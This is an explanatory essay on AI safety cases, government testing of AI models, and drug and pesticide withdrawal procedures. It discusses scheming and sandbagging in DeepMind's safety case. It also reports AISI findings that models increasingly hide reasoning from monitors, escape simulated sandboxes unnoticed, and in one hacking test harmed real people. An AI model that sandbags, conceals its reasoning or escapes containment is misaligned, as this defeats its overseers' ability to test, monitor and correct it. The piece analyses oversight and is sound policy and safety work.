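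DeepMind first argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, a basic understanding of what it is and where it is running. It then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six outside reviewers then examined the argument, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). Each reviewer first read the document alone, to avoid groupthink. They then tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Leveson. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little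 other contact with the company.

Much of what they found concerned the scope of the claim:

| What a reader would need to know | What DeepMind had published |
|---|---|
| What counts as "severe harm" | Some examples, but no threshold |
| What system the claim covers | Which models it tested, but no description of the tools, memory and safeguards around them in use |
| Who will use it, and for what | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google |
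| How long the claim holds | An informal limit covering "immediate successors" within four months |
| What decision it supports | Nothing clear; it may have been a research exercise |

These gaps change what the claim means. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use, so a mistake could do far more damage across Google than within one laboratory. The four-month limit had no measurable conditions, such as a level of capability at which the claim would lapse. This matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence DeepMind was relying on, such as a model's understanding of its own situation, which also makes it a more useful assistant.

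DeepMind also made a stronger claim in the diagram of its argument than in the abstract. In the abstract, it described a model that does badly on the tests as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. In the diagram, it wrote that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", leaving out "almost certainly" and any mention of scheming. A busy reader is more likely to look at a diagram than at the text around it.

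The reviewers' most interesting objection was to DeepMind's claim that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees.

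They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases ordinary checks failed without any need for stealth.

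How far these examples weaken the premise depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind left undefined. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. CrowdStrike meets that definition, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as large enough "to significantly harm humanity", and CrowdStrike might not meet that standard either.

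Both incidents were also accidents, so they can't show how easily somebody could cause such damage on purpose. But DeepMind stated the premise without exceptions, so one real exception refutes it.

### What the tests could support

Barrett and colleagues also judged that Gemini's poor test results gave moderate support to the claim that it lacked the abilities measured by these particular tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use.

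The difference follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a model without an ability always fails the tests, and that a model with the ability fails them half the time, either because the tasks are unlike its real work or because it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). A failure then only doubles the odds that the model lacks the ability. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the model lacked the ability should now think it 67% likely, well short of "almost certainly". These numbers are invented, and the reviewers declined to publish their own because they thought the estimates too subjective.

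DeepMind's argument may be less safe than it appears. The model would need both abilities, so the tests would have to be wrong about both, but a model that sandbagged on one set of tests would presumably sandbag on the other too. If each set had a 10% chance of missing a real ability, and the errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of the time. With sandbagging, that figure could be close to 10%. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacked both abilities instead of relying on its lacking just one.

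They doubted that any amount of this testing would be enough by itself. For systems that could cause severe harm, they wrote, engineers typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through tests alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Other industries therefore combine tests with evidence such as design analysis and experience of the system in use.

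The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In one, they set out the weaknesses of the tests. In another, they challenged the reliance on human oversight, which DeepMind had not described in detail. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can check, and the people overseeing them get tired or come to trust them. In the last, the reviewers looked more at the company than the model. Even perfect test results would not show who at DeepMind could veto a release, or whether the version in use was the one it had tested.

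### The reviewers' recommendations and DeepMind's candour

Barrett and colleagues recommended that a developer tell reviewers what decision the safety case supports, what its terms mean, and which version and setting it covers. They also wanted the developer to share its hazard analysis, identify what it sees as the weakest parts of the argument, and list the changes that would make the argument invalid. If the developer has to keep evidence confidential, it should say so, explain what part the evidence plays, and show the evidence to trusted outsiders. Reviewers should do some of their own analysis before they read the developer's, so that they do not simply adopt its view of the risks.

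A safety case should be signed by the company rather than by the employees who wrote it. People find it hard to give and take criticism when a colleague's name is on the cover, and the company takes responsibility for the release.

The reviewers called DeepMind's document unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and they praised the company for making its tests public. DeepMind had already identified 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including the possibility of sandbagging. It had also warned readers not to rely too heavily on its comparisons with human performance, and described some of its pass marks as "somewhat arbitrary".

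The review was arguably harsh in judging the document as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, since Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had done so. As a research paper, the document did not need a full description of Google's internal systems. However, DeepMind cited it in the model card, which describes Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and a reader of the card could easily have mistaken a sketch of an argument for a finished one.

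### Whether companies should write them

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm how developers think, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, since Greenblatt is objecting to the safety cases that companies are likely to write rather than the proper ones that Feakins and colleagues defend.

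The sceptics have a good point that a careless company, one that doesn't want to find problems, can hire consultants to produce an impressive document that may leave its managers less worried than before. The Ministry of Defence paid for almost exactly that. A safety case can't make a company care whether its operations are safe, and it will probably help most at companies that were already fairly careful.

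Supporters can point to the DeepMind review, in which the reviewers could challenge the premise about human oversight because DeepMind had written it down. If DeepMind had published only its test scores and a statement that the model was safe, the premise might have influenced its decisions without anyone outside knowing. But the review appeared nearly a year after the safety case, long after the four months had run out. Openness to criticism protects people only if the criticism arrives in time and the company has to respond to it.

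Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic also publishes what it calls risk reports, a name closer to the one Haddon-Cave wanted. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models in October 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In the first review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. That is more informative than a simple endorsement because outsiders can see which reasons METR found convincing. METR also worked more closely with the developer than DeepMind's reviewers did. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, and a company that disliked a review could decline to invite another.

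Even a well-argued safety case can give most readers false assurance. Few people will read a long technical document, and many will remember only that it exists. This matters most when officials rely on the document to decide whether a company may release a model.

### Changes to the document itself

Some of these faults are fairly easy to fix. The simplest fix is to state the scope in the top-level claim. DeepMind's claim could have read, "Gemini 2.5 Pro, used by DeepMind staff with the tools and oversight listed here, is very unlikely to cause losses above $1 billion through scheming before the end of September." This is clumsier than "could not cause severe harm", but it clearly doesn't cover all of Google or next year's model.

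A safety case should also have an expiry date, and should lapse earlier if the developer changes the model or gives it new tools or users. Expiry puts the burden of acting on the developer. The Reynobond certificate stayed in force while its maker ignored a dozen letters, because it remained valid until somebody decided otherwise. With an expiry date, the same silence would have ended it. (What should happen to a model already in use is a separate problem.)

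However, short expiry dates make outside review harder. The DeepMind review took three months, so even if it had started on the day of publication, only about one month of the four would have remained when it finished. Reviewers would need to start while the developer was still writing, and check later versions mainly for what had changed.

Developers should also publish their defeaters, including the ones they have not answered, and name whoever accepted the remaining risk. If the Nimrod safety case had opened with a list of its unresolved hazards, the ministry would have found it hard to approve it in an afternoon. A long list can hide the important items, just as too many warnings can on a drug label, so developers should rank the defeaters by how much the conclusion depends on each. Some defeaters might help someone misuse the system, so developers could describe those in general terms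 and give the details only to trusted reviewers.

An independent counter-case, published alongside the safety case with the developer's reply, would best answer Leveson's criticism. It uses confirmation bias by giving someone the job of proving the system unsafe. The DeepMind review suggests that this is affordable, since four person-months is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

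Reviewers are hard to keep independent when the developer hires them, because a reviewer who hopes for another contract may be lenient. Arconic and the French breast-implant maker both paid their own certifiers. A regulator or an insurer could choose the reviewers instead, and the developer could pay them the same fee whatever they concluded.

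## Government testing and approval of AI systems

Some governments now test AI models themselves instead of relying on what developers write about them. But as of December 2026, no American, British or EU authority has the job of deciding whether a company may release a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. China comes closer, since companies there must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. The United States, Britain and the EU have a mixture of voluntary tests, disclosure laws and a European certification scheme that has not started yet. Companies already mention government tests when they launch models, and customers could easily mistake a test for approval.

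### The American framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose advanced hacking abilities alarmed the US government. That June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order's wording puts this review before even a limited launch, though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release.

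The order sets no standard that a covered model must meet and does not require anyone to find the model safe or unsafe. The benchmark measures how dangerous a model could be in one field, so a customer could not learn from a score below the threshold whether the model might give bad medical advice or help somebody make a biological weapon.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but has not published it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define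 either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Various officials take part in each review, so no single office is responsible for it.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in September to publish the AI testing framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit seeking the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

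The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created a licensing system anyway. Two weeks after the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the programme a de facto preapproval regime.

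An analysis in Just Security takes the opposite view, that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress and that the courts would quickly stop him. This may be legally correct but make little practical difference. OpenAI did what the government asked, so no court had to decide whether the government could have required it.

### Britain's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests leading models before release if their developers agree. It can't approve or block a model. In 2024 it said that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". It has not sought more power since, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A test by the institute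 therefore shows only how a particular version of a model responded to what its staff tried.

The institute can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to the institute. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

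In August the institute reported that AI agents in a test of hacking skills had taken "sustained action against real people". It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and resumed most testing around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a developer had launched a model during the pause and said the institute had tested it, few customers would have known to ask which tests were missing.

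### The CE mark for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will create something closer to an approval, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Before selling one of these systems, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

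For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, providers will assess their own systems. Some biometric systems will need assessment by an outside notified body, as will AI in products that already require it under other laws. The notified body's number appears after the CE mark, so buyers who know this can tell whether an outsider was involved, but most will probably notice only the mark.

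These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a CE mark on an AI medical device covers only compliance with existing product law. Afterwards the mark will also cover compliance with the AI Act, but it will look the same. General-purpose models have separate duties under the Act and get neither a conformity assessment nor a mark.

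### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment and saying how far outsiders took part in it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. No official has to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer can comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

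New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty to publish a framework and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has opened a register of large developers. Developers could misuse their registration, as sellers of medical devices have done by advertising them as "FDA registered". Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws requires official approval before a release.

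| Process | Status in December 2026 | What it attests | What it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Operating; text unpublished | Officials had access to the model before release | That the model is safe, or which risks anyone examined |
| UK institute's tests | Operating; voluntary | The institute ran particular tests on one version | That the model is fit for release |
| EU conformity assessment | Starts December 2027 and August 2028 | The provider declares that the system meets the AI Act | For most listed uses, that anyone else checked |
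| California SB 53 | In force | The developer has published a framework and a report on each new model | That the framework is adequate |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | The developer has registered and published a framework | That the framework is adequate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | An independent auditor has examined the developer | That any particular model is safe |

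### How companies cite the tests

Companies were citing government tests well before the executive order. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the British institute had tested the model and shared the results with its American counterpart, but it did not say what the results were. In June 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it would let the government review its models (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). When it introduced GPT-5.6 later that month, it said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government. In July, Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

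These statements are useful, and none of them says that a government found a model safe. Customers may still infer this, as many surveyed cancer patients did when they read that a drug was "conditionally approved". But no comparable survey seems to exist for AI, and a company buying a model for its staff may ask harder questions than a patient would.

Some invented numbers show how much a misunderstanding of scope could matter. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw. Half of such flaws concern hacking, and the government's test catches 80% of those and none of the others. A flawed model would then pass 60% of the time. If a sound model always passes, the chance that a model has a flaw after passing is

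(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 6%

A buyer who thinks the test catches 80% of all flaws would put the chance that a flaw remains at about 2%. The test does justify some reassurance, but the actual chance is three times as high as she believes.

She could correct this if she knew what the test covered, so the secrecy of the American framework matters. Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to do well on published benchmark questions, or to do badly on purpose. But the government could name the risks it tested for without revealing any questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

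Confidentiality rules may also bind the government but not developers. The order makes the government's access subject to nondisclosure requirements, which presumably protect developers' trade secrets. A developer could announce that the government had reviewed its model, and officials who thought the announcement misleading might be unable to correct it. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether it addresses this problem.

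American officials have also become less able to publish what they find. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* describes similar agreements with three more companies. But in June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Its staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, and this request raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

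Private audits could cause the same confusion. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In January a company could therefore truthfully say that it had an external safety auditor before the auditor had examined anything.

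### Changes after the test

The product that customers use may differ from the one that officials tested. Axios reports that, under the American framework, officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This helps, but a developer can still change a model the week after its launch. Customers also connect models to new tools, and a test of a model that can only answer questions reveals little about what it might do with access to a company's email and bank account.

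Testers sometimes choose to examine a different version from the one on sale. For instance, they may switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do if somebody got around them. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but the result can make the product look more dangerous than it is, and it can't show that the safeguards work.

Evidence can also go out of date because the next model is different. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the notes in which it reasons about what to do next. An approver might reasonably accept a risky AI agent because a monitor would catch it misbehaving. But on 2 December 2026 the British institute, AISI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, based on its own tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI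 Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main experiments. Recent models could solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. They were also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. One recent model escaped unnoticed in a far larger share of attempts than earlier models.

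This last result needs careful interpretation because it comes from the weakest of the simulated sandboxes and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. It also excludes the majority of runs, in which the model refused to try. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, and it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The institute still considers monitoring useful.

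The danger is that approvers will reuse a premise they established on an older model. Suppose a monitor missed 15% of an agent's harmful actions when officials reviewed it, but misses 45% of its successor's, even though the monitor is the same. These findings don't undermine an old approval of an unchanged model, because that model is as easy to monitor as it ever was. OxyContin's label went out of date only because people learned more about the drug, whereas an AI product can also change.

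The study also offers some evidence on whether a tester that depends on developers for access will be too lenient with them. The institute published unflattering results about a named Anthropic model, which suggests it was willing to criticize a developer publicly. But it identified another model only by the code name DERWENT and did not disclose the developer. It may have had a good reason, such as the developer not having announced the model yet. Even so, that developer's customers can't use the result.

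### Writing a better decision

The simplest remedy is to put the scope and the untested risks on the face of the decision, where a customer will see them. For example, a testing body could publish this with each result:

> We tested version 12 for help with cyberattacks between 3 and 28 October, without internet access. We did not test help with biological weapons, use by children, or tasks longer than a day. We have not determined whether this model is safe.

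This takes almost no effort to write, but an attacker could use the second sentence to work out where to look. Officials could describe the most sensitive gaps in general terms and list the most important ones first, as with the defeaters in a safety case.

An expiry date would stop an old result from looking current. Under the AI Act, certificates from notified bodies will last at most four years for the uses listed in the Act and five for AI in regulated products, which is a very long time for this technology. Providers that assess themselves need no certificate, so their assessments will have no expiry date.

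Shorter approval periods require more testers. Suppose ten developers each have three models in use, and five people take a month to review one model. If approvals expired after six months, there would be 60 reviews a year, or 300 person-months of work, which would keep 25 people busy. If they expired after two months, the work would need 75 people. Either team would be small for a government, but the government might struggle to hire people with the right skills because AI companies pay far more. If the reviews fell behind, hospitals and other users could lose a working system only because its approval had expired, or officials could start extending approvals without checking the systems, much as the BBA tried to finish its review of the Grenfell cladding from brochures.

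Officials could instead review a system again whenever it changes materially. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider can describe some changes in advance and make them later without a new assessment. The FDA similarly lets manufacturers of AI medical devices get planned updates, and the method of testing them, cleared along with the device.

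A material change is hard to define. Too broad a definition may lead a developer to delay a security fix to avoid another review, while too narrow a definition can let a series of small updates produce a very different system without triggering one. The latter can happen with medical devices when regulators clear them by comparison with older ones. It would help to require developers to compare each update with the version that officials last tested, not with the previous update, and to leave them free to make changes that only restrict what a model can do, provided they report them.

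Approvers should also publish serious disagreements among their staff. FAA engineers recommended grounding the 737 MAX after its second crash, but the public learned this only years later from an inspector general. The FDA was more open in 2021, when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm and then released reviews in which its statisticians opposed approval. Several large hospital systems declined to give patients the drug, but the FDA's outside advisers had also opposed it publicly, so these refusals can't be attributed to the staff's objections alone. Under the American AI framework, outsiders don't know whether the officials who review a model agree.

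When an approver publishes dissent, staff may soften what they write if they expect a company's lawyers to read it. A developer's critics would also quote the dissent without the majority's reply. The approver could reduce both problems by publishing the reasons for each view without naming individuals.

Finally, approvers could limit how companies use a test in their advertising. California's SB 53 already prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. But the claim "the government tested our model before release" may be true. A stricter rule would let developers mention a test only alongside the official statement of what it covered, much as American drug advertisements must state the drug's main risks.

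Someone would have to enforce such a rule, and the FDA had too few staff to keep up with OxyContin's promotion. Enforcement may be easier for frontier models, because there are far fewer of them than drugs and their launches get a lot of attention. In the United States, developers might challenge the rule under the First Amendment, which gives advertising some protection. A voluntary programme could largely avoid that problem by making the rule a condition of taking part.

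### Two objections

Government testing of AI can create false assurance even without legal approval, because false assurance depends on what people believe, not on a test's legal status. When a news outlet reports that the government has given a model the green light, readers could reasonably conclude that it has been approved. One objection is that this concern is premature, since the countries concerned have no true legal approval of general-purpose AI. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the executive order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, but it also points out that the order builds the benchmark a compulsory system would need.

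The objection has some force. If few customers know about the tests, the tests can't have made many of them less watchful, and there is no good evidence either way. But the remedies are easier to introduce now than later, because companies that have built their marketing around a government's endorsement will resist any attempt to qualify it.

The other objection, that companies would have no use for an approval with exclusions and an expiry date, is weakest where the law requires approval. A company that needs a CE mark to sell hiring software in Europe will want the mark however plainly it is worded. Under the American framework, the main benefit to a developer is probably being able to launch without a dispute with the government, which doesn't depend on the wording either.

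The problem is more serious for the British institute, which can offer developers little except its expertise and reputation. Its tests give them useful information, including warnings about flaws they can fix before launch, but some developers may also value being able to say that the institute tested their models. Stricter wording would help a developer that submitted its model to months of testing, because customers could tell that model apart from one the institute had examined for a week. It would hurt the developer with the week-long test, which could stop taking part because the scheme is voluntary. The institute would then know less about the models that most need testing. A government could prevent this by making access compulsory, which Britain has not done.

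## How approvals are suspended and revoked

Even a carefully worded approval has to end if the evidence no longer supports it. Authorities have been withdrawing drugs, pesticides and aircraft for decades, taking from twelve days to several years to act after the decisive evidence became available. Their procedures differ in what the authority has to prove, who decides, whether people must stop using the product during the dispute, and what happens to units already in use.

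### Ordinary withdrawal of a drug

The FDA can withdraw an ordinary drug approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or if the evidence as a whole no longer shows that it works. It must first offer the maker a hearing, so it has to argue against its own earlier decision. The drug can stay on sale until the dispute is over, so the maker earns money from any delay.

It seldom gets that far, because makers usually leave first. Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, is a typical case. Its maker, Endo, had redesigned the tablets to make them harder to crush, and many of the people misusing them switched from snorting to injecting. Health agencies linked the injections to outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C. In March 2017 the FDA's advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and in June the agency asked Endo to stop selling it. Endo soon agreed, Brillient Corporation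 reports. The approval itself lasted until December 2020, when the FDA withdrew it at Endo's request. (The original OxyContin approval also outlived the product by three years.)

A company can refuse the FDA's request to withdraw a drug, but it would then have to defend the drug in public while doctors, insurers and injured patients' lawyers studied the FDA's case against it. Sales would probably fall whatever the outcome. If the company withdraws the drug voluntarily, it avoids a formal finding that the drug is unsafe and keeps some control over the timing, while the FDA avoids a long hearing. Companies therefore often withdraw drugs because the FDA could start formal proceedings, even if it never does. This threat is weaker when companies know the proceedings would take years.

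### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

American law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately, and hold the hearing afterwards, if he or she finds that the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary can't delegate this decision. Joseph Califano was the first to use the power. In 1977 he suspended the approval of phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

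*Memorandum and Order*, Corcoran's court decision on a challenge to the suspension of phenformin's approval, gives the dates. In October 1976, the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended removing the drug. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the secretary, Califano, on 22 April 1977. The FDA began an ordinary withdrawal on 6 May, with hearings due to start on 5 October. Califano suspended the approval on 25 July, before the hearings, and ordered general sales to end within 90 days, by 23 October.

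The FDA had estimated that phenformin was killing 4 to 60 patients a month and that the ordinary procedure could take another six to twelve months. At those rates, 12 to 180 people would have died during the 90-day delay if everyone had kept taking the drug. Califano allowed the delay so that patients could change treatments in an orderly way. He also planned a restricted supply for the few patients who had more to gain from phenformin than to lose.

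Seven doctors and six patients asked the court to block the order. They argued that the hazard could hardly be imminent when officials had long had much of the data. Judge Corcoran disagreed, finding it enough that serious harm was likely before the ordinary procedure could realistically finish. Oddly, this means that the slower the ordinary procedure is, the easier it is to justify bypassing it.

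Califano's criteria included how likely phenformin was to eventually lose its approval, how much harm it would do in the meantime, and what patients would risk by stopping it. These roughly correspond to the probability of danger, the harm and the lost benefit that any decision to suspend has to weigh.

No secretary seems to have used the power against a human drug since. In the 1980s the Health Research Group asked Margaret Heckler, then the secretary, to use it against Butazolidin and Tandearil, two drugs the group linked to deaths from blood disorders. Seven months later she asked for label changes instead, according to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. A cabinet member who must personally make the decision and defend it in court will probably use the power only in extreme cases.

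### Makena

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence that it probably helps, but the maker must run a further trial to confirm the benefit. If that trial doesn't confirm the benefit, the FDA may withdraw the approval without having to show that the drug is useless or harmful.

The FDA approved Makena, a weekly injection to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. In the trial behind the approval, fewer women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, but the trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier. In 2019 a confirmatory trial with nearly four times as many women found no significant effect on either early births or the babies' health. On 5 October 2020 the FDA's drugs centre, which had granted the approval, proposed withdrawing it, but the FDA did not issue the final order until 6 April 2023.

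Sales remained legal throughout those 30 months. Most of that time was spent arranging a hearing, judging by the dates in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). Within nine days, the maker asked for a hearing. The FDA took ten months to grant one, and the two sides then prepared for fourteen months, spending part of that time on disputes over documents. The hearing lasted three days, and the decision took another five and a half months.

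Covis, which by then owned Makena, accepted that the trial had not confirmed the benefit. It argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and that Makena should stay on sale for a high-risk group while Covis studied that group further. Its evidence included an analysis of 87 women it had picked out after the trial ended. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during another trial.

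The easier burden of proof mattered, because Covis might have won if the law had required the FDA to prove Makena ineffective. One adviser, the biostatistician Susan Ellenberg, pointed out that no study can prove that a drug has no effect. Another abstained from the vote on whether Makena worked, because nobody could say that it didn't.

Covis also said that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale. The patients' representative on the committee thought the opposite. She said that if she were offered a trial that might give her a placebo while she could still buy Makena, "I would find a way to get it." Her answer fits the survey in which fewer cancer patients were willing to join a trial if they could get a conditionally approved drug instead. But another adviser feared that women would avoid a trial of a drug that the FDA had just taken off the market.

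In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily if women could finish their treatment and pharmacies could use up their stock. FDA staff still wanted a formal order because, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, Covis proposed to leave only "at some point in the future" and an order would remove the generic versions at the same time. The commissioner and the chief scientist refused the wind-down, according to BioPharma Dive, and on the same day ended the approvals of Makena and eight generics (FDA, 2023). The order stopped further distribution between states but did not recall doses already supplied. The FDA advised patients with questions to talk to their doctors.

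### The faster procedure of 2022

In December 2022, too late to affect Makena's case, Congress replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting with the FDA commissioner or a deputy chosen for the case. The person who decides must not have taken part in the proposal to withdraw the drug and must not work for anyone who did. The maker can still ask for a meeting of outside advisers if such advisers haven't already considered the matter, and the public can comment.

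The FDA first used this procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It proposed withdrawal on 7 July 2023 and ordered it on 23 February 2024, according to its *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024). That took seven and a half months, a quarter of the time it took for Makena. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* notes that the law set no deadlines for the steps. Peter Marks, the official who decided the appeal, thought it helped that everyone knew what had to happen and when, according to Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

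Pepaxto was also an easier case. In the confirmatory trial, median survival was about five months shorter for patients who took it than for those on another treatment, although the difference in death rates could have been due to chance. The FDA's advisers had already voted 14 to 2 against the drug.

The faster procedure also applied only to the last stage of the process. The trial results had reached the FDA in May 2021. That October, six days before the advisers were due to discuss them, the maker, Oncopeptides, asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, and the agency cancelled the meeting. In January 2022 Oncopeptides changed its mind. The advisers met in September 2022, and the FDA proposed withdrawal nine months later. Oncopeptides had meanwhile stopped selling the drug in the United States, so this delay probably harmed few patients. But a company still selling its drug could gain most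 of a year of sales in the same way.

Pepaxto was only the third accelerated approval that the FDA had withdrawn by its own order, according to *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024). The others were Makena and, in 2011, the use of Avastin for breast cancer.

### The weedkiller DCPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which registers pesticides in the United States, can suspend a pesticide before any hearing if using it during the hearing would probably cause serious harm. On 6 August 2024 it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as onions and broccoli, in this way. This was the first such emergency action in almost 40 years, according to the EPA (2024).

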